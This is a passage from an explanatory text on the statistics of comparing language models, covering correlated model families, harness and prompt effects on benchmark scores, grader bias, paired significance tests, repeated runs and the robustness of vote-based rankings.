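Adding more models from the same families barely helps. Ten models from each of the four families would make 40 models but an effective number of only 6.3, and adding more from those families could never raise it above 6.7. One model from each of twelve families would give an effective number of twelve. A researcher who can afford one more model should therefore usually choose one from a developer not yet in the sample.

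The right value of ρ depends on the behaviour. In IndicSafe, Meta's three Llama models had similar rates of unsafe answers, while Cohere's two models had very different rates. The evidence on shared lineage also suggests that belonging to a family often matters less than one might expect. A ρ of 0.6 will be too high for many findings, but researchers who count every version as a separate model are assuming that ρ is zero.

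Resemblance within families also helps if the manager's system belongs to one of the tested families, because the results for that family are a better guide than the average of all models. With ρ at 0.6, the standard deviation within a family is 3.8 points, compared with 6 across all models.

### How often the choice of model changes a conclusion

Social scientists increasingly use language models to label texts, for example as civil or uncivil, and then run statistics on the labels. If human labels exist for the same texts, they can check whether a different model would have led to a different conclusion.

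Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, did this for 37 labelling tasks from published research. They formulated 2,361 hypotheses, such as that British Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. They tested each hypothesis with the human labels and again with labels from 18 models, using at least five prompts per task. They counted a conclusion as wrong if a model's labels showed a statistically significant difference that the human labels did not, missed one that the human labels showed, or showed one in the opposite direction.

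The rate of wrong conclusions was 31% for GPT-4o, the best model, and 50% for Llama-3.2-1B, the worst. This rate gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a difference in the human labels. Labels assigned at random would have led to wrong conclusions about 53% of the time. Where the human labels showed a difference, the models reversed it in 4% to 16% of cases.

The 31% rate includes every result that crossed the conventional threshold of p = 0.05, even one that moved only from 0.049 to 0.051, so it does not mean that a third of such studies are worthless. Errors were most common near that threshold, where false positives approached 70%. But they also occurred further from it, so the reversals are hard to dismiss as a technicality.

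Models with similar error rates can also be wrong about different hypotheses. Baumann and colleagues looked at hypotheses with no difference in the human labels and found that, for 94% of them, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference. With only the seven best models, the figure was still 70%. A researcher who tries several models and reports only one can therefore usually find a significant difference where the human labels have none, and readers would not be able to tell.

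### The across-model problem

Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, call this kind of dependence the "across-model problem" because there are many models, they change quickly, and it is unclear which results to trust. They call a finding robust if it holds when different models process the same data. Running one model repeatedly does not test this. Google's Gemma 4 was consistent on one task, scoring 0.5128, 0.5124 and 0.5144 in three runs on a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, but another model might score differently.

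Timoneda and Vallejo Vera tested how much the choice matters by running the same regression on each of three human-labeled datasets, changing only the source of the labels. They used five generative models with two types of prompt each, for ten configurations, and RoBERTa, an older and much smaller kind of model that they had trained on human labels from the same datasets.

| What the regression estimates | Generative models compared with human labels | RoBERTa compared with human labels |
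|---|---|---|
| Whether Republican legislators' tweets are more uncivil than Democrats' | Opposite sign in all ten configurations, significant in eight | Close |
| Whether political threats in articles became more common over the years | GPT-5.5 with examples in the prompt was close, while others were too high or too low | Slightly too high |
| Whether incumbents run more or fewer negative campaign ads | The best were close, others too high | Close |

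According to the human labels on the tweets, Republicans were *less* uncivil, but all ten configurations found them more uncivil. Someone who treated the configurations as a sample of models would conclude that an eleventh would probably agree with them. That might well be right, but the conclusion about Republicans would still be wrong. Random effects can show how far a result carries over to other models, but not whether it is true.

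The ten configurations were also far from independent. They came from five models, and different models tended to mislabel the same tweets. When at least one of two generative configurations mislabeled a tweet, both did so 52% of the time on average, compared with 13% if their errors had been unrelated. The overlap between generative configurations and RoBERTa was only 24%. RoBERTa's good results are less surprising than they look because it was trained on the same kind of human labels that served as the benchmark.

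Timoneda and Vallejo Vera recommend testing several models from different developers, plus one of a different type, and checking where each makes errors. They then recommend labeling a random sample of the texts by hand and using those labels to correct the regression. For the tweets, this correction brought even the worst configuration's estimate to within about 0.02 of the benchmark.

But the correction makes estimates less precise, and how much less depends on the model. With a tenth of the tweets labelled by hand, the 95% interval was 0.46 wide for the worst configuration and 0.30 for the best. The hand-labelled tweets alone gave a width of 0.25. Combining three open-weight models protects researchers from picking a bad model by accident, but it produced about the same width as the hand labels alone, so on this dataset researchers could have left the generative models out without losing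 precision.

In the chapter, Timoneda and Vallejo Vera also criticise a comparison by Barrie, Palmer and Spirling, which found that labels from language models varied more than labels from crowd workers. The comparison used several models but only one pool of people. A fair test would compare several models with several pools of people, since another team of research assistants might also label the texts differently. Conclusions depend on the model, but without such a test we don't know whether they depend on it more than they used to depend on who did the labelling.

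### How researchers choose their models

Researchers mostly choose models that are popular, accessible and affordable. Baumann and colleagues reviewed 93 papers on labelling with language models and found that more than 80% used a GPT model.

Motger, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mobile App Recommendation Dynamics in General-Purpose LLMs*, tested how consistently ten models recommend mobile apps, and they explain in unusual detail how they chose the models. They wanted results that would generalise across providers. They chose four commercial models by starting from market shares and requiring API access, output in a fixed format and web search. They also chose six open models, one from each major family, taking the highest-ranked version that would run on a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory.

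Each rule is sensible, but together they affect the findings. Motger and colleagues report that the commercial models gave much more stable recommendations than the open ones, but the open models had to fit on one consumer graphics card, so model size may explain the difference. The study also excluded Perplexity's Sonar because it kept breaking the required format, for instance by returning lists of varying length. That fault is close to the inconsistency the study was investigating, so the remaining sample may look more consistent than chatbots in general.

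Access also limits which models researchers can test. In *Selecting Language Models for Social Science*, Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar (2026) list 23 organisations with their model families, and only 11 of the organisations offer an API. They advise social scientists to start with small, open models. This suits a study that uses the model only as a tool, but not one about what chatbot users experience. They also warn that developers who want to show that a new model is superior tend to compare it with competitors that help their case.

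Which choice is best depends on the population the claim is about:

| Target | How to choose the models | How to average the results |
|---|---|---|
| All language models | Many families, with old and new, small and large models | Equal weight for each family, so that large families do not dominate |
| The frontier | The leading model of every major developer | Equal weight for each developer |
| What users encounter | The most widely used products, with their usual settings | Weight by share of use |

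For the first target, drawing at random from a list of models would be statistically valid but probably not useful. Stoltz and colleagues note that people upload one to two thousand models a day to Hugging Face, and most of a random sample would be variants that hardly anyone uses.

There are so few frontier models that researchers can test nearly all of them. If they test the leading model from every major developer, they aren't sampling. A fixed-effects analysis is then enough for a claim about this month's frontier, but a claim about next year's is still a prediction.

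Weighting models by use makes a result describe the work people do with them rather than the models themselves, and it can change the result noticeably. In the study by Baumann and colleagues, the rate of wrong conclusions is 38% when all 18 models count equally. Suppose that four fifths of all labelling work used one of the two GPT models in the study and the rest was evenly divided among the other 16. The weighted rate would be 33%. Baumann and colleagues chose equal weights to avoid assumptions about what researchers prefer, which is reasonable when nobody has good figures on use. But equal weights are an assumption too, and here they give a 1-billion-parameter Llama as much influence as GPT-4o.

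### Whether there is a population to sample from

All these calculations assume that the tested models are a random sample from a stable population, but researchers choose models because they have heard of them, and the population keeps changing as new models appear every week and old ones are withdrawn. Trott doubts that anyone can yet say what a representative sample of language models would be, which makes it hard for a study to specify its population. On this view, the study does not justify the precision of the interval from −6 to 22.

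The objection is correct that a 95% interval is guaranteed to cover the next model 95% of the time only if that model is drawn from the same population in the same way as the tested models. But much of psychology has the same problem, since, as Trott mentions, English speakers from Western industrialised countries have long been overrepresented. Psychologists still generalise beyond their participants, but they have become more careful about which people a finding covers, and evaluators can do the same in several ways.

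Researchers can choose a population narrow enough to define exactly. Trott's experiment used nine versions of each Pythia model that differed only in their random seed. "Models like these" then means other versions trained the same way with different seeds, and anyone with enough computing power could train a tenth. But few people outside the field care about another version of a small Pythia model.

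Evaluators can also explain the differences between models and not just average over them. In the results of Baumann and colleagues, the rate of wrong conclusions depends heavily on size. It was 50% for both models with about one billion parameters, one from Meta and one from Google. It lay between 35% and 37% for the three models with seven or eight billion, and was 32% for both of the models with 70 billion or more. Someone who knows only that a new model is a language model has to expect anything from about 30% to 50%. Someone who also knows its size can make a much narrower prediction, even if its developer was not in the study. The formula then becomes:

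θⱼ = μ + βxⱼ + uⱼ

where xⱼ is the model's size, usually on a logarithmic scale, and β is the change in the effect for each step in size. The remaining deviations uⱼ are smaller, and it matters less whether the sample contained too many small models. This works only for features that the researchers know and that vary within the sample. Many developers no longer publish the size of their models, and a system with a new kind of training lies outside the data whatever its size.

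Alternatively, evaluators can limit their claims to the models they tested. A study that reports results for ten chatbots, and claims nothing about others, doesn't need to define a population. That is enough for a buyer choosing among the ten. It doesn't help the manager, whose system is not on the list, and she will probably draw a conclusion about her system anyway. A rough prediction interval with its assumptions stated is more useful to her than ten exact results, provided she treats its width as the minimum uncertainty. A new model that differs from the ten in an important way, such as its search method, could easily fall outside the interval.

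## Designing a fair comparison between models

Suppose the personnel manager's company wants to replace its drafting system and has two candidates, A and B. She now needs to know only which of the two invents fewer court rulings, not how models behave in general. The research group can test both, but it has to decide what to hold equal. It could give both models the same prompt, settings and search tool, or let each developer choose the set-up in which its model works best. These designs measure different things, and A may win under one and lose under the other.

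### Equal conditions and best conditions

In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored both 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small turn-based puzzle games. Players get no instructions and must work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. The score depends on how far a model gets and how many actions it needs compared with human players.

The difference came from the harness, the software that gives a model its tasks and tools and manages its context during a test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it keep whatever notes it chooses. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the developer designed for its own models. For Astra, it preserves hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations (compaction). The table shows each run's score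 on the benchmark's hidden games and its cost to the nearest thousand dollars.

| Reasoning effort | Score: Standard | Score: Provider Adapter | Cost: Standard | Cost: Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
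| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The harness affected scores more than reasoning effort did. Astra scored 34 points higher on the Provider Adapter with reasoning off than on the Standard harness at maximum effort.

The dispute over which harness is fair began with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 7.8% on the official harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low score to two features of that harness. It discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game afresh each turn. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and switched on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much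 output. The company argues that evaluators should use these settings because its own products do.

ARC Prize's co-founder François Chollet largely accepted this. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he considers general-purpose settings fair if they are available to every API user and were not developed for the benchmark. He rules out harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark. In an earlier test reported by The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-crafted harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one, so the first score mostly measured how well the harness's designers knew the game.

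Chollet's rule still leaves what he calls "a potential parity issue", since different developers offer different features. Identical conditions also create a parity problem, because OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning in view, and a harness that removes this reasoning for every model may handicap some more than others. Neither harness therefore measures the ability of the weights alone. The Standard harness shows how models perform with the same limited help, which is useful to a researcher comparing them. The Provider Adapter is a better guide for a buyer whose software will use the same features.

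A comparison is unfair when it mixes scores from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own launch coverage, compared Astra's 99.9% on the Provider Adapter with Sol's 7.8% on the Standard harness. When both models used the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement over Sol. The headline claim that Sol had beaten Claude Opus 5 by 38.3% to 30.2% mixed different games as well as different setups. Sol's score came from the public games with OpenAI's settings, while Opus 5's came from the hidden games with the official harness.

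A good comparison of Astra and Sol would test both models on both harnesses, using the same games for all four combinations. If the research group has the resources, it should test the manager's candidates twice, once with a common set-up and once with each developer's recommended one. If A wins both times, her choice doesn't depend on which set-up is fairer.

### Prompts that suit one model better

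Even an ordinary prompt can favour one model. Suppose model A answers 80% of questions correctly with one wording and 72% with another, while model B gets 70% and 78%. A leads by 10 points with the first wording and trails by 6 with the second. Statisticians call this a prompt-by-model interaction. A prompt that was equally bad for both models would lower their scores by the same amount and leave the lead unchanged.

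Such interactions can be large. In Zahraei and colleagues' study of faithful summaries, the instruction that helped GPT-4o and hurt Gemma-3 12B changed the difference between the two models by 24 points. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) reports that many AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in several steps) cope well with technical faults but fail when someone rewords a request.

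Researchers should give every model several prompts with the same meaning and report how much one model's lead varies between them. To see each model at its best, they can instead adapt the prompt to each model, as long as they put equal effort into each. Suppose scores vary between prompts with a standard deviation of 3 points. The best of ten prompts will score about 4.6 points above the average prompt, so a team that tries ten prompts on its own model and one on a competitor's can give its own model a lead over an equally good one. Choosing the prompts on separate practice questions also keeps a lucky run on the test questions from deciding which prompt looks best.

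### Reasoning budget and cost

Most leading models let users choose how long the model reasons before answering. Each developer decides what its own settings mean, so running two models at the same setting, such as "high", doesn't give them the same reasoning budget.

Effort labels don't reliably predict cost, even within one model. On the Standard harness, Astra's run at maximum effort was the cheapest of the six. A model that understands a game presumably finishes it in fewer steps, which can save more than the extra reasoning costs. In the same table, low effort scored only half as much as no reasoning. Each setting had only one run, so it is hard to say whether that reversal would happen again.

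Researchers should therefore test each model at several levels and report the cost with each score. They can then compare models at the same cost, or compare how much each costs to reach a given score. ARC Prize calculates costs from public retail prices, which is what a buyer needs. But prices reflect business decisions as well as computing power, so they don't show which model is technically more efficient. TNW puts Astra's price per token at two and a half times Sol's.

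The comparison should also use settings that are available to customers. OpenAI at one point raised Sol's published score on ExploitBench, a security test, from 5.5% to 11.5%. According to TNW, the higher score reflected a reasoning level that the company doesn't sell. That score may be a correct measurement of the weights, but customers will not get that performance.

### Refusals

A refusal is neither a correct answer nor a mistake, and how evaluators count refusals can determine which model ranks higher. Suppose the results on 100 questions are as follows.

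| | Correct | Wrong | Refused | Correct among answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70 | 10 | 20 | 87.5% |
| Model B | 75 | 20 | 5 | 78.9% |

B answers more questions correctly, but the answers A does give are more likely to be correct. A is the better choice if the manager can easily look up what it declines to answer, and B is better if a refusal holds up her work as much as an error does.

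Leading models do differ this much in how often they refuse, as IndicSafe shows for Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 4. Evaluators should report correct answers, errors and refusals separately. If they compare only the questions that both models answered, and model A refuses mainly the hard ones, the comparison also excludes model B's answers to those hard questions. When a product passes a refused question to another model, as Claude Fable 5 does, the evaluator has to state which model's answer counts.

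### Contamination

A model may do well because its training data contained the test questions or very similar ones. If only one of two models was trained on them, its lead will shrink on new questions.

ARC Prize keeps its main test games hidden for this reason, but it can't test a commercial model without sending them to the company's servers. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) acknowledges that the hidden tasks in the previous version of the benchmark "carry some risk of leakage". The organisation requires companies not to keep the data, releases a new version about once a year, and compares scores on the public and hidden tasks. It regards the public games of ARC-AGI-3 as harder than the hidden ones, so it expects models to score lower on the public games. On the official harness, however, Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the hidden ones. This may be chance, since there are only 25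 public games, but the difference is worth investigating.

Even when a benchmark's tasks are hidden, developers who know the format can train a model on similar tasks. Claude Opus 5 set a record on ARC-AGI-3 with 30.2%, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed the model after the format had become public. Anthropic could therefore have trained it on similar puzzles without seeing the hidden ones. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8. It stated the hidden rules of one conventional game before its first move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in an unusual way. Ning considers this consistent with training on similar games, though his benchmark can't show what Anthropic did. Because the test is private, outsiders also can't check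 it for mistakes.

The best remedy is to write new questions of the same kind and see whether the lead holds. For the manager's candidates, a lawyer could base some questions on court rulings issued after both models' training ended. That would also make the test more like the manager's work, since she needs letters that reflect current law.

### Graders that favour their own family

When answers are too long or varied to check against a key, researchers often have a language model grade them. A GPT model, for example, may prefer answers by other GPT models because they resemble what it would have written. Hiding the models' names may not prevent this, because style can reveal which model wrote an answer, as the classifier by Sun and colleagues showed.

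Comparing the grader with people can reveal the problem, as long as the comparison is separate for each model. Suppose a GPT grader accepts 82% of a GPT model's answers where people accept 75%, and 74% of a Claude model's answers where people accept 73%. The own-family advantage is:

(82 − 75) − (74 − 73) = 6 percentage points

A grader's overall accuracy does not show whether it was equally strict with every model. In IndicSafe, for example, GPT-4o could have graded its relative GPT-4o Mini more or less strictly than other models, and its overall agreement with human annotators would not reveal this.

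A comparison is safer if the grader comes from a model family that isn't being compared and people also grade a random sample of each model's answers. Using several graders helps less than expected because leading graders from different companies make correlated errors. Six points of favouritism would be enough to reverse many published rankings, but favouritism isn't inevitable, so researchers should measure it in their own data instead of applying a standard correction.

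The order of the answers can also influence graders. Li and Ding (2026), in *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, had three models each accept or reject the same 30 research proposals in 200 different orders. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 73.0% of proposals that followed a rejection and 66.6% of those that followed an acceptance. GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed similar contrast effects, and Haiku's reached back three decisions. If model B's answers always came straight after model A's, and A's were usually good, these graders would judge B too harshly.

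Most researchers shuffle the order of the items and average the grades. Li and Ding show that this usually identifies the best item if it is clearly better than the second best. A more efficient design balances the orders so that every item appears equally often in each position and equally often directly after each other item.

Shuffling can still mislead when the question is which of two *groups* is better, such as all of A's answers or all of B's. In their statistical model, every item has an underlying quality, and an S-shaped curve turns quality into a chance of acceptance:

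chance of acceptance = 1 / (1 + e^−(quality + context))

Leaving context aside, if model A gives two answers of quality 1, the grader accepts each with a probability of 73%. If model B gives one answer of quality 4 and one of quality −2, its average quality is also 1, but the grader accepts them with probabilities of 98% and 12%, which average to 55%. Someone who reads the acceptance rates as quality would wrongly conclude that A is better, and more grading would only make that conclusion look more certain. Li and Ding recommend estimating the underlying qualities with their model.

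Whether this is an error depends on what the manager wants to know. If she can only use answers that pass, 73% against 55% is the right comparison, and the averages are misleading only if she treats them as a measure of quality.

### Whether the lead is larger than chance

Even under fair conditions, the research group has to work out whether one model's lead could be due to chance, for example when both models answer the same 500 employment-law questions.

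| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 350 | 50 |
| A wrong | 30 | 70 |

A is right on 400 questions (80%) and B on 380 (76%), so A leads by 4 percentage points. The 420 questions on which both are right or both are wrong contribute nothing to the lead. It comes entirely from the other 80, of which A wins 50 and B wins 30. A *paired* analysis uses this information. If b is the number that only A got right, c the number that only B got right and n the total, the 95% margin of error is:

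1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = 1.96 × √(80 − 0.8) / 500, or about 3.5 points

The lead is therefore somewhere between 0.5 and 7.5 points, and chance alone is an unlikely explanation. A common mistake is to treat the two scores as if they came from separate sets of questions:

1.96 × √(0.80 × 0.20 / 500 + 0.76 × 0.24 / 500), or about 5.1 points

This interval runs from −1.1 to 9.1, so the same data now seem compatible with B being better. The group would have to ask each model roughly 1,080 questions to reduce the margin to 3.5 points without pairing.

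Pairing helps because models tend to find the same questions hard. If A's and B's errors were unrelated, we would expect only A to be right on 96 questions and only B on 76. A would still lead by 4 points, but the margin of error would be 5.1 points with or without pairing. The overlap in the models' errors therefore makes it easier to tell which is better, though it also makes the models poor checks on each other.

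Readers need each model's result on each question, not just overall scores such as 80% and 76%, to calculate the smaller margin of error that pairing gives.

### Repeated runs

A model may answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time. Suppose two models each get 70% of tasks right. One always succeeds on the same 70% and fails on the rest, while the other has a 70% chance on every task. Over five attempts, the first model succeeds every time on 70% of the tasks, but the second does so on only 17% (0.7⁵). A company can route the first model's difficult tasks to a person, but it can't do this with the second because it doesn't know in advance which tasks the second will fail.

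The Princeton University researchers found that such differences are common. They tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, running each task five times, and found that models with similar accuracy could differ greatly in consistency. Accuracy rose steadily in models released between early 2024 and late 2025, but reliability, which includes consistency, robustness to rewording and the ability to predict one's own failures, improved only slightly. The researchers call these findings preliminary because they used few benchmarks. Mistakes in an answer key can also distort such measures, because a model that is right and confident looks overconfident if the key is wrong.

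Single runs also make it tempting to publish the luckiest result. ARC Prize runs each setting once. Astra's 99.9% is the best of six runs on the Provider Adapter, and the other five scored between 96.7% and 98.6%. The high-effort run beat the maximum-effort run, so differences of about a point may well be noise.

OpenAI's figures for the launch changed within hours. Fortune (2026) reports that a draft sent to journalists gave 98.6% for ARC-AGI-3, while the published post gave 99.99%. In ARC Prize's table, 98.6% is the score at maximum effort and 99.9% the score at high effort, so the company may have switched from one run to the other. OpenAI also changed competitors' scores. According to TNW, it lowered the score for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath from 87.8% to 78%, then raised it to 83%.

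OpenAI called changes between a draft and the final version normal and said that most evaluations vary by a few points. Both statements are plausible, but with that much variation, readers shouldn't take a lead of a few points in a launch table seriously. Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI proposes that companies say what changed when they revise a published score. Reporting the average of several runs, with the number of runs fixed in advance, would remove much of the temptation to choose the most favorable run.

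### The benchmark's questions and questions like them

Running a test more times gives a more precise score, but only for the questions in that test. A report from the US standards institute NIST, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3), therefore distinguishes two measures. *Benchmark accuracy* is how well a model does on the questions in the benchmark, and *generalised accuracy* is how well it would do on the larger pool of similar questions.

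The estimates of the two are often almost the same, but their uncertainty is not. Benchmark accuracy is uncertain only because a model's answers vary from run to run. Generalised accuracy is also uncertain because the benchmark could have contained other questions. For the difference between two models on n questions with k runs each:

benchmark margin = 1.96 × √(W / kn)

generalised margin = 1.96 × √((V + W/k) / n)

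W is the variance from run to run on the same question, and V is how much the true difference between the models varies from question to question. In the example of A and B, the two add up to about 0.158. A single run can't show how this total divides, so suppose that half is W and half is V.

| Runs per question | Margin for these 500 questions | Margin for questions like them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 points | 3.5 points |
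| 5 | 1.1 points | 2.7 points |
| 20 | 0.6 points | 2.5 points |

Now suppose A's lead after five runs is only 2 points. A is better on these 500 questions, since the interval is 0.9 to 3.1, but B may be better on similar questions in general, where the interval is −0.7 to 4.7. The models therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. More runs would hardly help, because the generalised margin of error can't fall below 2.5 points without new questions.

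Keller and colleagues tested 22 leading models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge questions in many languages). They compared simple averages with a *generalised linear mixed model*. In its simplest form, this method calculates the chance of a correct answer from a language model's capability and a question's difficulty, using the same formula as the Epoch AI index example. It is "mixed" because it treats capabilities as fixed quantities to estimate and difficulties as random draws from a larger pool. The result therefore extends to new questions from that pool, but not to a 23rd model, because the method does not treat the tested models as a sample.

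On the real data, the mixed model gave about the same generalised accuracy as the averages, but with narrower intervals. That precision depends on further assumptions, such as the difficulties following a particular distribution. Researchers can check some of these assumptions against the data.

The method also shows where the variation comes from. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, describes two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard on which a set of models averaged about 83%. In "Penguins in a Table", which asks about small tables of data, models did well on some questions and badly on others but answered each one fairly consistently. In "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether arguments are valid, they were less consistent when a question was repeated. Extra runs are therefore more useful for "Formal Fallacies", while extra questions are more useful for "Penguins in a Table".

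Estimated difficulty was barely related to how hard GPQA-Diamond's question writers had thought their questions were. People and models may find different questions hard, or the writers' difficulty labels may be inaccurate.

For most purposes, generalised accuracy is the more relevant measure, because people need a system that can answer more than the 500 test questions. But it covers only questions similar to those 500. If they are all about dismissal, a margin of 2.7 points doesn't extend to letters about parental leave.

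### Many comparisons at once

With ten models there are 45 possible pairs. If all ten were equally good, testing each pair at the usual 5% level would still find a significant difference in about two of them. A common remedy is the Holm correction, in which researchers sort the p-values from smallest to largest, compare the smallest with 0.05/45, the next with 0.05/44 and so on, and stop at the first that exceeds its threshold. A's lead over B has a p-value of about 0.03, which would be significant if A and B were the only models in the study, but even as the smallest of 45 p-values it would be far above the required 0.0011.

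The opposite mistake is to call two models equal because the difference between them is not statistically significant, when the study may have been too small to detect one. To show that two models are practically equal, researchers choose the largest difference they would consider unimportant, say 5 points, and check whether the whole 90% interval for the difference lies between -5 and 5. For A and B the interval is 1.1 to 6.9, which extends past 5, so the result does not show that they are practically equal.

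Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues (2026) used both methods in *Response drift across frontier large language models*. They had 47 people compare ten chatbots' answers to 62 questions against expert-approved reference answers, which produced 29,140 ratings. The average deviation from the reference was 47.0% for Claude, 49.4% for Gemini, and between 77.6% and 80.5% for the other eight chatbots. All 28 pairs among those eight were equivalent within 5 points, and 24 were equivalent within 3. In 10,000 random resamples of the data, Claude and Gemini always took the top two places, while the order of the other eight kept changing. The results therefore support dividing the chatbots into two groups, but not ranking them from one to ten.

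It is less clear what the groups mean. The ratings measured how closely an answer matched a single reference answer, and a correct answer can differ from the reference. Random ratings would have produced a deviation of 50%, so eight leading chatbots did much worse than chance, which is hard to believe if the ratings measured quality. Claude and Gemini may have given better answers, or their answers may just have resembled the references more, and correcting for multiple comparisons can't show which.

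Claude and Gemini nearly tied for the top overall score, but their results differed widely by field. In professional knowledge, Claude's deviation was 45.9% and Gemini's was 82.7%, about the same as that of the eight weaker models. In reasoning, Gemini did better, with a deviation of 26.3% to Claude's 40.1%. For someone who needs help with employment law, the results for that field are a better guide than the overall score.

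### How votes become a ranking

Arena and similar websites need no answer key, because they rank models by users' votes between pairs of answers. Not every pair of models meets equally often, so the share of votes a model wins would depend on its opponents. The usual solution is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model a strength s and assumes:

chance that i beats j = 1 / (1 + e^−(sᵢ − sⱼ))

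If A beats B in 60% of votes, A's strength is 0.41 higher than B's. If B also beats C in 60% of votes, the statistical model puts A 0.81 above C and predicts that A would win 69% of votes between them, even if no one has compared them directly. A computer finds the strengths that best fit all the votes and usually converts them to a scale like chess ratings, on which a lead of about 70 points corresponds to winning 60% of the time and a lead of one point to winning 50.14%.

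Such a small lead can depend on very few people. MIT's *Study* (2026), a news article, describes research by Jenny Huang, Yunyi Shen and colleagues, who looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change which model ranks first. They couldn't try every combination, because even one ranking with just over 57,000 votes has more than 10¹⁹⁴ ways to remove 0.1% of them. Instead, they estimated how much each vote influences the result and removed the most influential ones. They then recalculated the ranking from the remaining votes, so the check on whether first place changed doesn't rely on the estimates.

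Removing two of the 57,000 votes changed which model ranked first. On another platform, which uses expert judges and better prompts, changing the top model required removing 83 of 2,575 votes, or about 3%. Many of the influential votes looked like mistakes, where a user had chosen the clearly worse answer.

The method searched for the two votes whose removal would most affect the ranking. Removing two votes at random would rarely matter. The result mainly shows that the top two models were practically tied. If two models met 1,000 times and A won 501 to 499, removing three of A's wins would put B ahead, but the margin of error is about 3 percentage points, so A's lead was already too small to be reliable. The finding is a serious problem for a headline that names a winner, but a much smaller one for a ranking that reports such models as tied.

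The test is still useful alongside a margin of error because it identifies the votes that decide the ranking, so people can check them for mistakes or manipulation. The researchers also suggest asking users how confident they are in each vote. But even a ranking that passes the test shows only what these voters preferred for these prompts. A personnel manager's prompts may be quite different, and voters who don't check court rulings may prefer an answer that cites an invented one.

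### How many conditions a stable ranking needs

A ranking of models can also change with the tasks. Astra scored twice as high as Claude Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3 with the Standard harness, but TNW reports that both scored 67 on Artificial Analysis's index for coding agents. A study needs more tasks if its ranking has to hold across a wider variety of them.

*Kernel-based External Validity of Experimental Studies* offers a way to estimate how many conditions, such as datasets or subtasks, a comparison needs. Each condition produces a ranking of the same models. The paper defines a study's external validity as the probability that two independent repetitions of the same size, each with newly drawn conditions, would give similar results.

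"Similar" depends on the research question, which the method expresses as a *kernel*, a formula for how alike two rankings are. Suppose one subtask gives the order A, B, C, D and another gives A, B, D, C. If the question is which model is best, the rankings agree completely and the similarity is 1. If the question is about the whole order, one of the six pairs has changed places and the similarity is e^(−1/6), or 0.85. The distance between two repetitions of the study then follows from three averages:

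distance² = similarity within study 1 + similarity within study 2 − 2 × similarity between the studies

If the two studies contain the same rankings equally often, the distance is zero. The researcher chooses a tolerance ε and asks how many conditions each study needs for the distance to stay below ε in, say, 95% of repetitions.

A small preliminary study is enough for an estimate, because the distance shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of conditions. Let q be the distance that 95% of repetitions with n conditions stay below. The required number is then approximately:

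n* = n × (q / ε)²

With 10 conditions, a q of 0.40 and a tolerance of 0.312, the researcher needs about 17. Halving the tolerance would quadruple that number.

The paper applies this to an earlier study of 32 encoders, which are methods for turning categories such as "married" into numbers. It adds datasets ten at a time and stops when the estimated number needed is no larger than the number already tested. The estimate was 13 after 20 datasets and 12 after both 30 and 40, so testing more than 20 would have changed little. The paper also used all 40 datasets to simulate repetitions of the study with 13 datasets each, and 97.5% of these repetitions were within the tolerance.

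The paper also applies the method to BIG-bench, where the required number varied with the task and the question, so thirteen is not a recommendation for language models. Some rankings there looked perfectly stable because nearly all the models failed nearly all the subtasks and tied for last place every time. A high stability value is therefore informative only if the models perform differently.

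The method also treats the available conditions as the only ones. If a benchmark's 40 datasets are unlike a reader's own work, a ranking can be stable across all of them and still be wrong for that work. The paper gave a model the worst rank wherever it had no result, and did not measure how much this affects the estimate. Because the models stay the same throughout, the estimate does not show how the ranking would change if a new model were added.

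## How people divide work among several AI systems

The personnel manager already uses two AI systems for every letter, one to draft it and another to check it. A fair comparison can show her which of two systems invents fewer court rulings, but it treats them as alternatives. Economists call regular use of several competing services *multi-homing*. A *multi-model workflow* is a piece of work in which someone uses two or more AI systems. Either can occur without the other. Someone who writes code with Claude and plans holidays with ChatGPT is multi-homing, but uses only one system for each task. A person with a single subscription may have a multi-model workflow without knowing it, because the service can pass requests between models.

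### Five patterns of use

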